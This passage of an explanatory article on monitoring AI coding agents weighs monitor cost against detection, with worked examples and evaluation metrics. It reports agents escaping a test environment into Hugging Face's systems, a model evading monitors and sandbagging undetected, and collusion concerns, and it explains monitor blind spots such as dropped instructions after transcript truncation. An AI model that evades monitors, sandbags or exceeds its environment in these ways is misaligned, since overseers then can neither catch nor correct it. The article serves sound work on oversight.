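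In one optional mode, the agent writes code that calls several tools, and the monitor reads the code once before it runs instead of checking each call, so those calls get less scrutiny. The monitor also looks in the transcript every time for instructions such as "don't push", so a restriction no longer applies if the software shortens a long transcript and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

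Anthropic describes the cost only as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call". In August it stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens. For enterprise and API customers, separate classifier calls still count toward usage, but no separate calls are made when the server does the review. Because Anthropic now pays for more of the tokens, it has more reason to keep most verdicts to one word.

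### OpenAI's case for a strong monitor

OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents uses far more computation per verdict. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's private reasoning, and assigns the conversation a category and a severity level. The model apparently ran at its highest reasoning setting. The agents can reach company systems and inspect the code of some safeguards, so OpenAI has more to lose from a missed case than most operators.

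Over five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations received a moderate severity rating, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation received the highest rating, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or at most one for every 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to investigate. Anthropic's monitor blocks about 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions. That rate is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm, but investigating every block would overwhelm human reviewers.

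OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage, mainly traffic from custom or local set-ups. At 0.1%, 10,000 of every ten million trajectories would go unmonitored.

A reader asked a researcher who works on the monitor whether a scheming model would decide not to report itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought the strongest models were still, on balance, the best choice for monitoring. One reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. That obsession may lead an agent to break rules, but it gives a second copy of the model no obvious reason to cover for the agent.

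The researcher added that OpenAI checks every trajectory with several different monitors, including older models. An older model may not share a newer one's faults, so it can serve as a check on the newer one. Unlike in a cascade, the operator pays to run every monitor on every trajectory.

Older models aren't necessarily cheap. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 costs more per token than the GPT-5 models. The "mini" models are cheaper, but they are trained partly to imitate larger models in the same family and might pick up the same faults. An operator worried about collusion may do better with a small monitor from another family.

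### Why nobody can count the misses

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. The additional incidents show that the monitor finds things people overlook, but the match with employee reports is weaker evidence of how much it misses. If employees had reported 20 incidents, for example, a monitor that misses 14% of such incidents would still have had about a 5% chance of flagging all of them. Employees also tend to report incidents that are easy to notice, which are probably easy for the monitor to detect too.

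A company can count false alarms by reading what the monitor flags. To count misses, it would need to know which of the millions of unflagged trajectories contained misaligned actions. If one in 100,000 did, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 at random to find one, and they might not recognise it. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

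Running several monitors helps a little, because a company can discover that one monitor missed an incident when another catches it. Incidents that every monitor misses stay hidden.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's results give a monitor's miss rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but a staged test gives a miss rate only for the attacks it includes, and the company noted that several features made this one easier than real use. Anthropic's 52 cases are real, but they include only actions that someone noticed.

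### From coding agents to everything with tools

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research work such as training and evaluation. The monitoring covered more than 99.9% of coding traffic but was little help against this attack, which began outside that traffic.

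Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security monitoring tool had also alerted OpenAI on June 27, about two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. A better monitor wouldn't have fixed the company's failure to respond to them.

OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. It has extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a training run as well as take up staff time.

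OpenAI says the expanded monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already knew what the attack looked like when it made this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI also temporarily slowed model development while it improved its monitoring and other protections, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

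When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended this monitoring to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. The monitor is a system of classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action, but in other products, such as the API, the task stops.

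OpenAI warned that its new monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In March, the company's internal monitor could report a problem only after a session had ended. The new monitor can intervene, as Anthropic's does, so its false alarms now affect customers directly.

#### A model that reveals less

Astra also makes it harder to judge how well monitoring works. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, where Astra is less likely to put incriminating information, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. Astra also did better on other tests, including some that measured the models' actions, so the drop is probably at least partly real.

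Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. The news site Transformer quoted OpenAI as saying that if a model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

A monitor that deliberately underperformed would look like one that had found nothing, and OpenAI has no count of missed cases that would reveal the difference. This weakens the case for relying only on the strongest model as a monitor. It also makes OpenAI's use of older models as additional monitors more valuable, even if they detect less on average.

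Anthropic's classifier never reads the agent's reasoning, so an agent can't fool it by writing less there. For the same reason, it can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Anthropic considers this kind of monitoring complementary to monitoring that reads the reasoning, though running both costs more than running either one.

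## How to measure cost against detection

A stronger monitor is worth running if it catches enough extra misaligned actions to justify its cost. The price of running it is easy to look up, but having people review what it flags can cost more.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator runs a million agent trajectories, of which 100 are misaligned. A small monitor costs $0.002 per trajectory, catches 80% of the misaligned ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold, shown in the middle column, it catches 95% and flags 5%. A large monitor costs $0.02 per trajectory, catches 90% and flags 0.5%. A person reviews every flagged trajectory, at $5 per review.

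| | Small monitor | Small monitor, lower threshold | Large monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned trajectories caught | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 49,995 | 5,000 |
| Cost of running the monitor | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $50,400 | $250,500 | $25,400 |
| Total | $52,400 | $252,500 | $45,400 |

The large monitor costs ten times as much to run as the small one at its original threshold, but its total cost is about $7,000 lower and it catches ten more misaligned trajectories.

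The large monitor costs $18,000 more to run than the small one but saves about 4,990 reviews, so their total costs are equal when a review costs about $3.60. If reviews cost less than that, the small monitor is cheaper overall but still misses more. At $3 per review, the small monitor costs about $32,200 in total and the large one about $35,300, so each of the large monitor's ten extra catches costs about $300.

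Five dollars is a plausible cost for a quick review of a false alarm, based on five minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, says a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes and sometimes also interrupts a user.

Subtle misbehaviour takes much longer to review. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave people 90 minutes and AI assistance to decide whether a researcher had sabotaged a project. At $60 an hour, 90-minute reviews would raise the totals to about $909,000 for the small monitor and $478,000 for the large one.

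The example also assumes that reviewers recognise misalignment when they see it. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors reached an AUC of 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. Reviewers with those error rates would confirm about 46 of the large monitor's 90 catches, along with 1,550 of its false alarms. Sabotage by an expert is unusually hard to spot, so reviewers should do better on ordinary mistakes. Even so, an operator should measure the reviewers' error rate as well as the monitor's.

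### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses)

Both measures depend on how common misaligned trajectories are. The table compares a test set, where half the trajectories are misaligned, with the traffic in the example, where one in 10,000 is.

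| | Accuracy, half misaligned | F1, half misaligned | Accuracy, one in 10,000 | F1, one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitor | 89.5% | 0.884 | 99.0% | 0.016 |
| Small monitor, lower threshold | 95.0% | 0.950 | 95.0% | 0.004 |
| Large monitor | 94.8% | 0.945 | 99.5% | 0.035 |
| A monitor that never flags anything | 50.0% | 0 | 99.99% | 0 |

On the balanced test set, the small monitor with the lower threshold scores best on both measures, although it would cost the operator more than five times as much as the large monitor. In the example's traffic, a monitor that never flags anything has the highest accuracy.

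F1 is also a poor measure in that traffic because it weights misses and false alarms equally. A monitor that caught only 10 of the 100 misaligned trajectories but raised no false alarms would score 0.18, about five times the large monitor's score. Few operators would accept 80 more misses to avoid $25,000 in reviews if a single miss could result in a deleted database.

### Recall at a stated false alarm rate

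AUC doesn't change with the share of misaligned cases, but it also doesn't tell an operator how many flags will be real. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. Anyone who knows a monitor's recall and false alarm rate can calculate its precision for any share π:

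precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. Precision also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. It was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with only "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. A report on a monitor should therefore describe the harmless test cases as carefully as the misaligned ones.

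Abbasi and colleagues also tested two models with one published monitor prompt, AlignmentCheck. Given this prompt, a model judges whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The tests used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test suite for planted instructions.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Hijacked runs caught | 90.0% | 88.3% |
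| False alarm rate | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked | 9.6% | 32.0% |

The two models have similar AUC and recall, but Llama would raise more than four times as many false alarms as Claude. If one run in 10,000 were hijacked, as in the worked example, only about one flag in 430 would be correct even with Claude.

This doesn't prove Claude is the better monitor, because a stricter threshold might reduce Llama's false alarms without losing many catches. On AgentDrift, a set of synthetic trajectories, Claude's precision was lower than Llama's (5.4% against 7.3%), but a Llama model wrote those trajectories, which may have made them easier for Llama to judge.

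Comparing recall at the same false alarm rate separates a model's skill at detection from its tendency to flag. Ben-Levi and colleagues define their objective this way because reviewers' time is limited. The operator should set that rate by how many trajectories reviewers can check. A 10% limit, common in research, would mean about 100,000 false alarms per million trajectories.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

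Researchers should set the threshold on data they don't use to report results. Choosing it on the test cases inflated Pramod and colleagues' timing score by about 0.12 on average.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor with a high AUC can still perform badly at a preset threshold. Gao trained probes to predict whether an agent was about to follow a planted instruction. One had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Three other monitors had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms but flagged 18.7% to 20% of the harmless test cases. The test tasks were different from those used to set the thresholds, and Gao calculates that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. A report should therefore give both the intended false alarm rate and the actual rate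 on the test data.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a minimum number of harmless cases. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is no higher than α, an operator needs at least

m = log δ / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases, even with the threshold at the highest score among them. For 95% confidence in a 5% rate, that is 59 cases. For the large monitor's 0.5%, it is 598. One of Gao's test sets had only 23, so Gao set no threshold and reported no detection rate.

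Small samples can also make it impossible to tell which monitor is cheaper. Suppose the operator in the worked example had tested the large monitor on 1,000 harmless trajectories and seen five false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The large monitor would be cheaper only if its rate were below 0.64%, which falls inside that interval, so the test wouldn't show which monitor is cheaper even if the other figures were exact. Testing more harmless trajectories would narrow the interval.

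Detection rates are also uncertain when they are based on few cases, such as the 52 behind Claude Code's miss rate. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 misaligned cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 71% to 87%. If it catches 90, the interval is 83% to 94%. When two monitors judge the same cases, comparing them case by case usually shows more clearly which one detects more than comparing their intervals does.

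Ten runs of the same task also provide less information than runs of ten different tasks, because a monitor that misjudges one run of a task is likely to misjudge the others. Abbasi and colleagues therefore grouped their AgentDojo runs by user task and resampled whole groups to calculate their intervals.

### Prices and delay

A cost in dollars needs a date and token counts, because without them readers could mistake a price cut for a better design. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports that its monitor uses 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each trajectory, and that about 90% of the tokens are input. At 4,000 tokens per step and 3,000 for setup, a 20-step trajectory takes 83,000 tokens. At the OpenAI prices used earlier, that costs 1.2 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 93 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. These costs are approximate, because models divide text into tokens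 differently and write answers of different lengths.

Delay needs to be measured separately because it doesn't follow from price. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram measured both price and delay for a monitor with 27 billion parameters. When the graphics card handled one call at a time, a verdict took 33 seconds, though one in ten took longer than 55. The agents they tested took 5.8 to 30 seconds per turn, so waiting for the monitor would more than double the time each action takes.

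When 24 calls ran together, each used only 3.2 seconds of the card's time. This lowers the cost of each verdict, but the agent doesn't necessarily get its answer in 3.2 seconds. Reports on a monitor that checks actions before they run should therefore include its typical and slowest response times, measured under the load the operator expects.

### Drawing the frontier

A chart of recall against cost makes it easier to compare many monitors. The cost-detection frontier consists of the monitors that no other monitor beats on both measures. A monitor off the frontier is a poor choice, because another one detects more for less money.

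If the chart counts only the price of running the monitor as cost, the small monitor with the lower threshold beats both alternatives in the worked example, because it costs $2,000 and catches the most. The chart would not show its 50,000 false alarms. Researchers can avoid this by comparing all monitors at the same false alarm rate or by including the cost of reviews.

When reviews cost $5 each, the small monitor at its original threshold is off the frontier, because the large monitor is cheaper and catches more. At $3, it is back on the frontier. The small monitor at its lower threshold stays on the frontier at either price because it catches the most. At $5, it catches five more cases than the large monitor, at an extra cost of about $41,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much damage a missed case would do.

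### Counting calls or whole episodes

A low false alarm rate per call can still mean a high rate per trajectory, as in the earlier example of 50 checks. Raghav (2026) measured both rates in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. An agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's calls, a probe used that agent's activations to predict whether the call would leak the secret.

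Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B as the agent, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls. But it also flagged at least one call in 59% of the episodes where the agent was pressed for the secret and never gave in. These episodes had a median of 23 calls. If each call had independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, 69% of these episodes would have had a false alarm, but false alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes.

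If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call gives the reviewer's workload. If a flag stops the agent, the operator needs the rate per episode. This probe would interrupt most well-behaved agents. When Raghav raised the threshold to interrupt only about one in twenty of them, the probe caught just 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. That result is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold set on the training episodes interrupted 29% of the well-behaved agents in the test.

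The budget in the worked example depends on whether the false alarm rate is per call or per trajectory. If the small monitor's 1% applied to each of 23 independent calls rather than to the whole trajectory, about 21% of harmless trajectories would contain a false alarm, and reviewing them would cost about $1 million instead of $50,000.

### When a higher threshold doesn't help

An operator with too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but this works only if the false alarms have lower scores than the real ones. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. Depending on the combination, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false, and their scores overlapped with those of the real alarms. Of the 27 alarms the monitors rated least suspicious, 12 were false, about as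 many as in a random selection. A higher threshold would therefore have removed real alarms almost as readily as false ones.

Their remedy is a separate model that ranks the alarms by how likely they are to be false. For each combination, the model learns from 40 known-safe trajectories that the monitor passed, plus a pool of unlabeled alarms. Learning from confirmed examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture is called positive-unlabeled learning.

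The confirmed examples are not typical of false alarms, since the monitor passed them. Yan and colleagues therefore adjust these examples to look more like trajectories the monitor would flag. During training, they also penalise the model less for ranking an alarm as safe if the alarm could plausibly be false. They then combine the rankings of several such models into a single ranking and refine it using similarities between alarms.

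The table shows how many false alarms a reviewer would find near the top of each ranking. The figures for the new method are averages over three training runs.

| Alarms reviewed | Monitor's own scores | Second opinion from Qwen2.5-7B | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12 | 18 | 22.7 |
| 52 | 24 | 28 | 37 |
| 104 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The method only changes the order in which people review alarms, without suppressing any. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, only 94 of the roughly 200 at the top of the ranking were false, so dismissing those 200 unread would have discarded more than a hundred real ones.

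The method may also help less in ordinary traffic. About half of the 510 alarms were false, whereas in the worked example at least 98% would be false. False alarms would then be easy to find, and the operator would need a ranking that puts the few real cases first. The counts in the table don't measure how well the method ranks them.

### What a fixed test set can't show

The wording of synthetic trajectories can reveal their labels. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in AgentDrift, and it reached an AUC of 0.999. Each category of trajectory had its own template, so even the token "2026" helped distinguish them, appearing in 74% of ordinary harmless trajectories but only 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, the same classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. When they retrained it on AgentDojo, it reached 0.996, largely by recognising a few fixed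 phrases in the attacks. Comparisons between a trained small monitor and a prompted large one should therefore include test data from a source that the small one was not trained on.

Labels written by a language model cause a different problem, because a monitor can score well by making the same mistakes as the labeller. Raghav avoided this by using a program that counted a leak only when the exact secret appeared in the agent's output. But this rule would miss a reworded leak, and it wrongly counted two episodes as leaks when the agent had only written the secret back into its own file, which the operator allowed.

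A fixed test set also keeps using the same agent's behaviour after operators move to better agents. If the monitor stays the same, it falls further behind the agent, and an old test score will overstate what it can catch. Shenoy and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what to expect, because a human expert played a highly capable saboteur. Claude Fable 5.1 reached an AUC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the sabotage methods, even though the AI auditors couldn't run experiments. Weaker models did about as well as the human auditors or worse. The study had only 22 project records, all from one saboteur, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a cheap monitor could fall behind as agents approach expert level. Operators should therefore repeat the comparison whenever they upgrade the agent. Recorded trajectories also can't show how an agent would change its behaviour to avoid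 detection.
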